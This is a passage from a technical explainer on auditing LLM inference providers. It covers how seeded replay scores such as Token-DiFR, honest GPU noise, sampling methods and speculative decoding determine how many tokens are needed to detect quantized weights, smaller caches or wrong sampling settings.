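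In offline tests, where all the requests were available at the start, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of the tokens, even when every request needed repeatable output. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. However, each check briefly pauses all requests, and the system can't reuse stored results from earlier turns of a conversation.

Someone with the same GPUs, software and settings as the provider could in principle use any of these systems to check for exact equality, which Karvonen and colleagues say would make verification simple. However, the systems make results repeatable only within one setup. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a repeatable calculation may give a different value on another type of GPU or with another version of the underlying software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*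 describes the same problem when the number of GPUs changes, even with batch-invariant kernels.

Repeatable modes can also have faults. One of vLLM's automated tests generates the same text in two ways with batch invariance switched on and checks that the results match. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* reports that the test sometimes failed on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware.

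Most providers are unlikely to slow their whole service by a third for verification, and LMSYS recommends its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still need statistical tests because real deployments use different engines, kernels and GPU types.

### How much noise honest runs produce

To measure honest noise, Karvonen and colleagues generated text with five honest setups and replayed it through vLLM on a single H200, a recent NVIDIA GPU. They used random sampling, but both sides had the same seed, so any mismatch came from the logits and not from a different random draw. Each run produced between about 400,000 and 800,000 tokens. The last two rows of this table show runs that the researchers treated as violations, for comparison:

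| Setup that generated the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| vLLM, four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| vLLM, one A100 (an older GPU) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| vLLM, four A100s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |

According to the paper's text, over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier. This is true of 13 of the 15 honest combinations in the table. Both exceptions involve Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. Its match rate was 97% on a single A100 and 95% under Hugging Face. The Hugging Face rate is lower than the 96% for a copy with an 8-bit cache.

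For the two smaller models, the gap between honest runs and violations is clear. All five honest setups match at the same rate, and even the 8-bit cache produces about three times as many mismatches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the margins overlap as much as the match rates do:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | Mean margin | Margin that 1% of tokens exceed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
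| Hugging Face, one H200 | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 |

These figures leave out tokens that the reference's top-k or top-p filter would have excluded. On the remaining tokens, the honest Hugging Face run had larger margins than even the 4-bit copy. But the 4-bit copy returned excluded tokens more often (1.1% of the time, against 0.2%), which probably helps a verifier tell the two apart.

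Karvonen and colleagues could not say whether the noise comes from the mixture-of-experts design or from details of the two engines. In their data, the Hugging Face run has 29% more tokens than the vLLM run on the same hardware, while the other honest runs of this model differ from the vLLM run by less than 1% in token count. The two setups may therefore have differed in something besides rounding, such as when an answer stops.

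### Setting the threshold

To set the alarm threshold, a verifier can generate text on trusted hardware with every setup it is willing to accept, replay all of it and pool the scores. If this produces 1,000 honest batches of the same size as those it will test, the verifier can aim for a 1% false-alarm rate by setting the threshold at a score that only ten of them exceed. The sizes must match because averages over fewer tokens vary more by chance, so smaller batches need a higher threshold.

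The test should flag only scores above the threshold, because a very low score means that the provider's setup resembles the verifier's more closely than most setups in the pool do.

Pooling protects honest providers with unusual hardware, but each noisy setup in the pool raises the threshold and makes small violations harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues included the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an 8-bit cache became hard to distinguish from honest noise. Pooling also takes a lot of work, since the verifier needs access to every GPU type and engine on its list.

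The researchers suggest a simpler method for practical use. The verifier runs a single reference setup and changes it by a known amount, for example by switching to an 8-bit cache or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier uses the resulting score as a threshold and flags any provider that scores higher.

If the verifier tolerates as much deviation as an 8-bit cache causes, the limit on the mean margin for Qwen3-30B-A3B would be about 0.02. The test would flag the 4-bit copy, which had a mean margin of 0.05. It would normally pass a copy with 8-bit weights, which had a mean margin of 0.01, so a verifier who objects to 8-bit weights needs a stricter limit. The honest A100 run would be right at the limit, and the test would flag the honest Hugging Face run. With this method, the verifier doesn't have to test every possible setup, but it can't guarantee that all honest setups will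 pass.

### Who decides what is benign

Karvonen and colleagues let the end user decide which differences are acceptable. They excluded the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from their main analysis because they considered noise comparable to that of an 8-bit cache too large to accept. But they kept the single-A100 runs, whose margins were also about as large as those of the 8-bit cache. Accepting an older GPU while rejecting a different engine is reasonable, but the size of the noise alone does not justify it.

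A better practical reason to leave Hugging Face out of the baseline is its speed. In tests by Pape and colleagues, its transformers library generated 12 tokens per second with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, while vLLM generated 127. A commercial provider is unlikely to choose the slower one, so leaving it out should lead to few false accusations against real companies. A verifier checking a provider that uses vLLM should also run the reference model in vLLM, because running it in the transformers library would probably produce similarly large margins even if the provider is honest.

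A provider could also argue that an 8-bit cache is benign, since honest setups can differ by as much. The customer might object that the provider chose the smaller cache to save memory and did not disclose it. As with 8-bit weights, whether the cache counts as benign depends on what the provider promised.

Some customers have reason to be stricter about changes of engine. Pape and colleagues found that the share of harmful prompts that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Hidden defaults may account for part of the difference. Even so, a company that tested a model's safety on one engine may not consider a switch to another harmless.

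If providers stated their GPU type, engine and version in the specification, the verifier could use the same setup and avoid many of these mismatches. Pape and colleagues also recommend that APIs return a system fingerprint, a label that changes whenever the serving setup does. Without such information, the verifier should decide which setups to accept before it scores any provider. Otherwise, it could pass a borderline provider by adding a noisy setup to the baseline, or fail it by removing one.

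## Replay with a shared random seed

The greedy test covers only requests at temperature zero. At the higher temperatures typical in production, the server picks each token at random, and an honest provider often returns a token other than the most probable one. But the sampling seed determines every draw, so a verifier who knows the seed and the sampling code can repeat the draws with the reference model's logits and work out which token the provider should have returned. Karvonen and colleagues call their score for this comparison Token-DiFR ("Token-Divergence-From-Reference").

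### The Gumbel-max trick

vLLM and most other modern engines choose a random token by adding noise to the logits and taking the highest result, a method called the Gumbel-max trick. The server first rules out the tokens that top-k and top-p exclude. It then draws a noise value g_i for every token i in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. The token with the highest sum wins:

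returned token = the i with the highest ℓ_i + T · g_i

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can produce from a random number u_i spread evenly between 0 and 1:

g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

A u of 0.5 gives noise of 0.37, while a u of 0.99 gives 4.6, which is sometimes enough to put an unlikely token ahead of a likely one.

With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Let w_i = exp(ℓ_i / T), the numerator in the softmax formula. Dividing the sum ℓ_i + T · g_i by T gives ln w_i − ln(−ln u_i), so the token with the highest sum is the one with the smallest (−ln u_i) / w_i. Since −ln u_i behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average, (−ln u_i) / w_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens w_i times a minute on average. When several such events are independent, the chance that event i comes first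 is its share of the total rate, w_i / Σ_j w_j, which is the softmax probability of token i.

vLLM draws the waiting times directly, using a separate generator for each request that has a seed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, engines prefer this method because it runs more efficiently on GPUs than the main alternative.

### Scoring a returned token

The verifier runs one forward pass over the prompt and the reply, as in the greedy test, and then regenerates the noise for each position. If c is the token that the provider returned, its score is

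Token-DiFR = min( max_i(ℓ_i + T · g_i) − (ℓ_c + T · g_c), cap )

This score is the margin from the greedy test with noise added to both terms. At temperature zero the noise disappears and the two scores are the same.

Suppose that T is 1 and that the reference model and the seed give these values at one position:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Logit plus noise | Margin if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
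| A | 5.0 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The verifier expects B. If the provider returned A, a verifier without the seed would not find it suspicious, because A is the most probable token. A verifier with the seed would compute a margin of 0.4 for A. Rounding could explain that margin only if the provider's logits for A and B differed from the reference's by a total of 0.4, for example with A 0.2 higher and B 0.2 lower. Margins this large are rare in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B. On one H200, only about one token in a thousand had a margin above 0.12.

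A wrong temperature could explain the mismatch. B's noise is 0.8 higher than A's, and A's logit is 0.4 higher than B's, so the sampler picks A at any temperature below 0.5. A provider that promised a temperature of 1 but used 0.4 would have returned A here.

A single margin of 0.4 is still weak evidence, especially for a noisy model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the verifier averages the margins over many tokens, as in the greedy test.

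Karvonen and colleagues also ran the correct models with the wrong seed. Their results show how much information the seed carries. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of the returned token, which a verifier can compute without the seed:

| Model | Matching tokens, right seed | Matching tokens, wrong seed | Mean margin, wrong seed | Mean surprisal, right seed | Mean surprisal, wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
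| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 85% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Changing the seed leaves the surprisal almost unchanged, because the text is still a fair sample from the right model, but the margins rise from nearly zero to between 0.27 and 0.51. At least three quarters of the tokens match even with the wrong seed, because many tokens are so probable that the noise rarely changes them.

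The mean margin under the wrong seed equals the mean surprisal. At T = 1, the highest noisy sum averages ln Σ_j exp(ℓ_j) + 0.577, where 0.577 is the mean of the Gumbel noise. A token chosen with unrelated noise averages ℓ_c + 0.577, so the expected margin is −ln p_c, the token's surprisal. If a verifier finds that the mean margin is about as large as the mean surprisal, the two sides are probably using different noise, and the weights may be fine.

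### Excluded tokens and the cap

The verifier applies the same top-k and top-p filters as the provider. If the filters exclude the returned token, the verifier sets that token's logit to minus infinity, so the margin is infinite and the token's score equals the cap.

An honest provider can return a token that the verifier's filters exclude if the token lies close to the cutoff. In the example, A and B have a combined probability of 0.9711, so with a top-p of 0.971 the verifier would keep only those two. If rounding lowered the provider's total to 0.9709, the provider's filter would also keep C, and the provider could return C if C's noise were high enough. The verifier's filters excluded 0.04% to 0.05% of the returned tokens in the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.92% for the 4-bit copy.

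Excluded tokens are especially useful for detecting a sampler that is looser than promised. When Karvonen and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, the ordinary margins stayed tiny because the same noise was only scaled up by 10%. But the higher temperature spread the probability over more tokens, and the verifier's filters excluded 0.85% of the returned tokens. With a stricter sampler, which used a top-p of 0.85 instead of 0.95, the provider never returned an excluded token, but it left out some tokens that the verifier expected, and 1% of the margins were above 1.12.

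The verifier sets the cap from the honest baseline. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the 99.9th percentile of the honest margins for detecting quantization and the 99.999th for detecting rare bugs. For Llama 3.1 8B, these percentiles are roughly 0.12 and 4. With a cap of 0.12, A and C in the example would count the same, and a few extreme tokens could not hide a small, steady rise in the other scores. With a cap of 4, C would count eight times as much as A, which helps detect a fault that affects only one token in a hundred but makes that token badly wrong.

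### Variants of the score

The simplest variant is the match rate, which needs no cap but doesn't measure the size of each mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues consider it inherently worse at distinguishing honest runs from deviating ones.

A likelihood variant goes the other way and gives large margins extra weight. It assumes that the noise in a margin Δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and computes

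ln Φ(−Δ / σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.08, the chance for A is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the logarithm is −15. For C it is about −805. C's margin is 8 times A's, but its likelihood score is more than 50 times as large. The gain was modest at best, mostly for rare bugs, and σ is one more number to calibrate, so Karvonen and colleagues kept the capped margin as their default.

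Rinberg and colleagues use a fuller version that estimates the chance that the returned token beats each of the other leading candidates when all their logits contain some noise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens still received the worst possible score, so the researchers also check the token's rank by raw logit. Most sampled tokens are among the top 16, so a token with a bad score but a high rank is less suspicious than one far down the list.

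### Engines that draw differently

Hugging Face's transformers library and Ollama use inverse-probability sampling, which needs only one random number per token. The engine lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u, and returns the token whose interval contains u. In the example, A runs from 0 to 0.581, B from 0.581 to 0.971, and C from there to 1, so a draw of 0.60 selects B.

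Rounding moves the boundaries between the intervals. Karvonen and colleagues model this by keeping the boundaries fixed and making the draw noisy instead. They place a normal distribution around u and measure how much of it falls within the returned token's interval, which runs from a to b:

score = ln[ Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ) + ε ]

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. With σ = 0.01 and u = 0.60, about 97% of the distribution falls within B's interval, 3% within A's and almost none within C's. If the API returned A, that would be only a little suspicious, because the draw missed A's interval by just 0.019. If u were 0.75, almost none of the distribution would fall within A's interval, and A's score would drop to the minimum.

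Under inverse transform sampling, the plausible alternatives to a token are its neighbors in the vocabulary, which may be unrelated to it. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and an error in one probability shifts every boundary after it. Under Gumbel-max sampling, only a token whose noisy score is already close to the highest can exceed it. Changing the temperature changes how far a given logit error moves the boundaries in inverse transform sampling, so a verifier may have to recalibrate σ for each temperature. The Gumbel margin is in units of logits at every temperature, so it doesn't need this recalibration.

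Hugging Face and vLLM can choose different tokens even with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reproduced vLLM's sampler in code for their Hugging Face runs, so the mismatches in those runs came from the forward pass rather than from random sampling.

A verifier with the right sampler can still fall out of sync with the API's random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if top-p leaves only one candidate, Ollama returns it without drawing a random number. A verifier that draws one anyway is then one number ahead for the rest of the reply, so every later comparison uses the wrong noise. vLLM does not have this problem. An engine can avoid it by computing the randomness for each token from the seed and the token's position, instead of taking the next number from a running sequence. The sampler in Zeng and Zanette (2026), *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than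 You Think*, does this by hashing the request's seed, the position and the vocabulary entry, so two GPUs can produce the same noise without exchanging data.

When a sampler has no convenient formula, a verifier can simulate it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the reference logits, running the provider's sampling code with the shared seed, and repeating this about 1,000 times with fresh noise. To get the score, the verifier computes the share of trials that produced the returned token, adds a small constant in case that share is zero, and takes the logarithm. In the Gumbel example, if each logit had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, A would win in about 2 trials out of 1,000. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would practically never win.

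This Monte Carlo score works with any sampler that the verifier can run, and often performs almost as well as the formulas. However, 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish a chance of one in a million from a chance of zero. To save time, Karvonen and colleagues simulate only the 100 tokens with the highest logits.

### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, much as a verifier does in a replay. Karvonen and colleagues report a typical speedup of two to three times. The standard method preserves the output probabilities of ordinary sampling from the large model, but the server no longer chooses each token just by adding random noise to that model's scores and taking the highest.

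Let p be the large model's probabilities and q the draft model's. The server treats each token in one of three ways:

| Kind of token | How the server chooses it |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The draft model proposed token x, and a random number u between 0 and 1 satisfied u · q(x) ≤ p(x) |
| Rejected and replaced | The proposal failed this test, so the server drew a new token with probabilities proportional to p − q, counting negative values as zero |
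| Bonus | All the proposals passed, so the server drew one more token from p |

Suppose the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, as in the example, and the draft model gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. If the draft model proposes B, the server accepts it when u is at most 0.65. Otherwise it returns A, the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. The draft model proposes B 60% of the time, so the server returns B 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of the time, which matches the large model's probability for B.

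The ordinary Token-DiFR score would be unreliable here. The provider might correctly output token A after rejecting a proposal, while the verifier, taking a single noisy maximum, gets token B. An honest provider could then appear to have used the wrong seed.

Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record which of the three rules produced each token. The verifier runs both models over the text and computes how likely each token was under the recorded rule and the seed, allowing for noise in both sets of logits. For instance, if the log shows that the server accepted B when u was 0.9, the large model's probability for B must have been at least 0.54. The reference model gives B a probability of 0.39, and noise is unlikely to explain the gap. This check could expose a provider that saves money by accepting the draft model's tokens without checking them, which *FlashProve-Next* lists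 among the realistic ways to cheat.

The second forward pass takes little extra compute because draft models are usually small, but the verifier needs the draft model's weights, so a provider that trained its own draft model would have to share them. There are also many versions of speculative decoding. According to Rinberg and colleagues, some accept only the exact token that the large model would have chosen, while others also accept a token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. Each version needs its own scoring rule and perhaps its own log. Neither group has tested the proposal, partly because vLLM 0.10, then the current version, did not support speculative decoding. Zeng and Zanette ran speculative decoding in vLLM in 2026, so that obstacle is gone.

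### Making the draft model irrelevant

A provider can avoid the extra log by using the same Gumbel noise whether or not it uses a draft model. The large model's choice at each position is still the token with the highest ℓ_i + T · g_i. The server keeps the draft's tokens until one differs from the large model's choice, replaces that token, and discards the draft tokens after it. The draft model therefore affects only the speed. In the example, the server returns B whatever the draft proposed. The Token-DiFR score applies without changes.

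*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) demonstrated this with a Gemma model of 27 billion weights and smaller Gemma models as drafters. When asked whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently, the large model gave the same answer with every drafter, whereas under the standard method it gave three different answers, depending on the drafter. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the idea to several drafts at once and proves a conditional form of the same property. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves that, for diffusion language models, a fixed table of Gumbel noise makes the output independent of the drafter without changing the sampling probabilities.

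*FlashProve-Next*, the proof system for API replies, requires a rule of this kind and excludes the standard accept-or-reject method. The stated reason is that the standard method's output depends on more than the large model's logits and the noise. The two positions are compatible, because Karvonen and colleagues' proposal replays the draft model as well, while *FlashProve-Next* leaves the draft model out of what the provider has to prove. Under the *FlashProve-Next* rule, a provider may write the whole reply with a cheaper model and then check it with the real one, as long as every returned token is the one the real model would have chosen.

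A machine-checked proof shows that generation with a draft model delivers the same tokens that step-by-step selection would give on the same logits. But the large model processes several tokens at once when it checks a draft, which can change the rounding in the logits, so a near tie may come out differently than it would without a draft model. A verifier has to allow for this as it does for other noise from an honest provider.

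The sampler in *FlashProve-Next* also differs from vLLM's. It divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, chooses a group by Gumbel-max, and then chooses a token within the group by inverse-probability sampling. This reduces the number of random values the proof has to cover, but makes drafts less useful. In a simulation with artificial logits and moderate noise, the draft's choice matched the large model's 74% of the time, compared with 85% for plain Gumbel-max and 30% for pure inverse-probability sampling. No measurements with real models exist yet.

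Sharing the noise can also make drafting faster. Zeng and Zanette give the draft model the noise in advance, so it can prepare the continuations that the large model is most likely to choose in that run. With drafts that branch into several possible continuations, generation was up to 24.6% faster than when the same draft models did not receive the noise, and the output was exactly what ordinary sampling with that noise would give. They did not compare their method with the standard accept-or-reject method in the same system, so the result does not show how much speed a provider would gain or lose by switching.

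### Penalties and output constraints

A server may also change the logits before it adds the noise, for example with a repetition penalty. If B had appeared earlier and the penalty took 0.5 off its logit, B's noisy score would fall from 5.5 to 5.0 and A would win with 5.1. A verifier that did not know about the penalty would give A a margin of 0.4, even though the server was honest. The verifier already has the earlier tokens, so it needs only the penalty's formula and strength to apply the same penalty.

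Constrained decoding makes larger changes. Customers who need output in a fixed format, such as JSON, can supply a schema, and at each step the server excludes every token that would break it. If the schema ruled out B, the provider would correctly return A, and the verifier would have to remove B before finding the highest score. Removing B also changes the other probabilities, so the verifier must apply the constraint and the top-p filter in the same order as the server.

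*FlashProve-Next* treats constrained decoding as exact. A fixed program turns the public schema into a list of allowed tokens for each step, and every returned token must be on the list. Allowing no tolerance is reasonable because the list depends only on the schema and the text so far, so rounding cannot change it. In a replay, a forbidden token should count as evidence of a fault or a different schema, however high its probability. Karvonen and colleagues have not evaluated constrained decoding.

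### What the provider has to expose

The greedy test needs no special help from the provider, but a replay with a shared seed does. The provider has to make the following available:

- A seed for each request, which the customer can set and the server actually uses.
- The random generator, including how it turns the seed into noise for each position and token.
- The sampling method and the order in which the server applies the temperature, top-k and top-p.
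- Any penalties or other adjustments to the logits, and the program that turns a schema into a list of allowed tokens.
- For standard speculative decoding, the draft model and a record of which rule produced each token.

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's API thousands of requests with fixed seeds and found that repeated replies differed at only a few positions. The seed therefore works, but an outsider who doesn't know how the server turns it into noise can't predict the first reply, even with the weights.

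For providers that use vLLM unmodified, most of the list is already public. The core sampling code in such an engine is typically a few dozen lines long, and Karvonen and colleagues' scoring tool works with unmodified vLLM. The high match rates between A100 and H200 GPUs suggest that vLLM's noise is the same on both. A provider with its own sampler would have to publish it, and the verifier would have to write a separate scoring function for it.

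Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies serving open models adopt one common sampling method. They argue that this would slow servers very little because sampling rarely limits their speed. The more elaborate sampler in *FlashProve-Next* reduced vLLM's throughput by 4% to 7% on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The slowdown should be smaller for larger models, which spend much more time on each forward pass.

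Providers that want to keep their own sampler could offer the common one as an optional mode. This would be easier to introduce but have the same weakness as the greedy test, because a dishonest provider could run the right model only in that mode. A shared seed is therefore most useful if it works on ordinary requests. A provider checking its own servers can set this up without anyone else's agreement, because it controls the sampler and can record the seed of every request.

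## How many tokens it takes to detect a different configuration

With a shared seed, about 300 tokens are usually enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the 16-bit original. Detecting an 8-bit cache can take thousands of tokens, and in one experiment 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect a small change in temperature. Karvonen and colleagues got these figures by testing Token-DiFR on the three models whose honest noise they had measured.

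### Three models in nine configurations

The specification required 16-bit weights served with vLLM, a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 50 and a fixed seed. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each answered 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, in nine configurations. Five were the honest setups from the noise measurements. The other four each broke the specification in one way: an 8-bit key-value cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed.

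The paper reports about a million output tokens per configuration, which would be the total if all 2,000 replies reached the 512-token limit. The counts in its appendix are lower, between about 380,000 and 810,000.

The researchers replayed every reply through the reference model and split the scored tokens in half. They used one half to choose the cap and train a simple classifier, and the other to test it. Each batch was 1 to 10,000 tokens drawn at random from one configuration, and its score was the average of their capped margins.

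The tokens in a batch came from many different replies, so they were nearly independent. A single 300-token reply may give a customer less evidence than a random batch of 300 tokens, because the whole reply could be on a subject where the next word is easy to predict. It is better to spread the same number of tokens over many prompts.

### Results for the hardest model

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the noisiest of the three models and therefore the hardest to check:

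| Deviation | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC below 1% false alarms | Average power below 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 73% |
| Wrong seed | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | Over 99% |
| 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 58% |
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 95% |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 8-bit cache | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 | 18% |
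| 8-bit cache | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 | 86% |
| 8-bit cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 | 0% |

The last column converts the stricter AUC into the average share of deviating batches that the test flags at false-alarm rates below 1%. The conversion assumes the standard rescaling, in which random guessing scores 0.5 and a test that catches no deviating batches scores 0.4975. The lowest value in the paper's results is 0.4975, which is consistent with this assumption.

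The paper's headline claim, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the test still missed about one 4-bit batch in twenty at that length. The ordinary AUC is even more misleading for the 8-bit cache, where it was 0.92 at 300 tokens but the test caught fewer than one batch in five. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version repeats the claim unchanged.

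Karvonen and colleagues do not say next to these figures which honest baseline they used, but the results are consistent only with the pool of four vLLM setups. The test detects the change of temperature when the baseline comes from the verifier's own setup alone, and it struggles to detect the 8-bit cache when the pool also includes the Hugging Face runs.

The two smaller models were easier to check, even with all five honest setups in the baseline. For these models, detecting 4-bit weights or a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000. The researchers consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens sufficient for most purposes, which costs a few cents at a few dollars per million tokens. The result applies to the whole batch, which at this size contains a dozen or more replies, so it does not show which replies came from the wrong configuration.

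### Why a few sentences are not enough

A wrong configuration still produces the reference model's token most of the time (92% to 93% with 4-bit weights, 76% to 85% with the wrong seed), so a short sample may not reveal it. There is a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) that ten tokens from the 4-bit copy of Llama all match. In 300 tokens, a verifier can expect about 24 mismatches from the 4-bit copy and about 3 from an honest provider.

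The size of the mismatches also matters. For the 4-bit copy of Llama, the mean margin was 0.04 and the standard deviation, which measures how much individual margins vary, was 0.21. The honest mean was close to zero. An average over n tokens varies much less than a single token does. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is the original one divided by √n:

0.21 / √300 ≈ 0.012

0.04 / 0.012 ≈ 3.3

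A batch of 300 tokens from the 4-bit copy therefore scores about 3.3 standard errors above zero on average. With only ten tokens, the shift would be 0.6 standard errors, and it would often be hard to tell from random variation.

To estimate how many tokens a test needs, a verifier also has to allow for variation in the honest batches. If batch averages follow a normal distribution, a test with 99% power and a 1% false-alarm rate needs about

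n = [ 2.33 · (σ₀ + σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀) ]²

tokens. Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest margins, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the deviating ones. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With an honest mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.04, the formula gives these figures for Llama:

| Deviation | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Tokens by the formula | Tokens in the experiments |
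|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.51 | 1.23 | 35 | 100–500 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.04 | 0.21 | 210 | 100–500 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.01 | 0.08 | 780 | 1,000–5,000 |

These estimates are rough, partly because the paper rounds its means to two decimals, so a reported mean of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The normal distribution is also a poor fit for small batches, because most margins are zero and a few are large. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the number of tokens needed grows as deviations get smaller. Halving the shift in the mean quadruples that number if the spread stays the same.

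The calculation also leaves out the tokens that the verifier's top-k and top-p filters exclude. In 300 tokens from the 4-bit copy of Llama, a verifier can expect about 2.8 such tokens, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 from an honest provider. If the tokens were independent, flagging every 300-token batch with two or more excluded tokens would by itself catch 76% of the 4-bit batches and wrongly flag about 1% of the honest ones.

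### Providers that deviate only sometimes

In the experiments, every token in a deviating batch came from the wrong configuration. But a provider could send only a tenth of its requests to a 4-bit copy. The shift in Llama's mean margin would then fall from 0.04 to 0.004, and the formula would give about 4,700 tokens instead of 210.

A verifier can also judge each reply separately. Guo and colleagues calculate how many replies this takes if the provider cheats on a share α of requests and the test catches a share d of those, with no false alarms. The chance that N randomly chosen replies all pass is

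(1 − α · d)^N

If α is 10% and d is 1%, a verifier has to check about 3,000 replies to reduce this chance to 5%. That number does not depend on how many requests the provider serves in total.

How often a test detects a different configuration depends on the text. When a model counts upwards, for example, one token has nearly all the probability at each step, so quantization hardly ever changes the output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured this effect on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, using a test that compares visible answers instead of replaying them. The test flagged 42% of a 4-bit copy's answers to a prompt with many plausible answers, but only 6% of its answers to a more predictable one, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. With the unpredictable prompt, about 72 requests would be enough to detect a provider that used the 4-bit copy for a tenth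 of them. The result also depended on the model, so the paper does not present it as a general law.

A verifier can probably use fewer tokens by choosing open-ended prompts, because ordinary chat, which Karvonen and colleagues used, should provide more evidence per token than arithmetic or boilerplate code.

### Matched and mismatched hardware

Collecting more tokens reduces the effect of chance, but not the lasting differences between honest setups. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of honest baseline therefore mattered as much as the number of tokens:

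| Honest baseline | 4-bit weights or wrong seed | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier (one H200, vLLM) | Detected | Detected | Detected within a few thousand tokens |
| Four vLLM setups | Detected | Detected with up to 10,000 tokens | Not reliably detected |
| Four vLLM setups and Hugging Face | Detected | Hard to detect | Not reliably detected |

The temperature change became undetectable once the honest run on a single A100 was included. That run had a mean margin of 0.02, while the run at temperature 1.1 had a mean below 0.005. The temperature 1.1 run used the same GPU type and engine as the verifier, so hardware added almost nothing to its score. If the verifier sets the threshold high enough to avoid accusing the honest A100 provider, the deviating provider also passes.

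The AUC of 0.77 fits this explanation. If one of four honest setups always scored higher than the deviating provider and the other three always scored lower, the AUC would be 0.75, no matter how many tokens the verifier collected.

The experiments may overstate how much mismatched hardware hurts detection, because all the deviating runs used the same GPU type and engine as the verifier. If a provider raised the temperature on an A100, noise from that GPU would add to the provider's score and probably make the change easier to flag.

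In the matched setup, the change in temperature is easy to see from the share of tokens the filters excluded, which was 0.40% at temperature 1.1 and 0.01% in the honest run. The filters excluded 0.11% to 0.12% of tokens in the other three honest vLLM setups, so pooling the honest setups removes most of this contrast.

A good cap can recover some of what pooling loses. Without a cap, the honest A100 run and the 8-bit cache had the same mean margin, 0.02, yet the test separated the cache from the whole pool at 10,000 tokens. This is probably because the A100 run had fewer mismatches but some very large ones. In the A100 run, one token in a thousand had a margin above 4.02, compared with 1.80 for the cache. A low cap reduces the weight of these large mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues report that a suitable cap can reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

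In greedy audits, too, the number of tokens is often not the main limit. The *token-difr* package checks about 20,000 tokens per provider, and its documentation gives a variation of 0.1 percentage points in the match rate between runs. This agrees with the standard error for a match rate of 98%:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 20,000) ≈ 0.001

The drop from 8-bit quantization would be clearly distinguishable from this variation. However, re-encoding the text would cause a similar drop, which a larger sample does not correct.

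A verifier who could reproduce the provider's rounding exactly would not need to pool honest setups. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce GPU rounding.

### Faults that affect one token in a hundred

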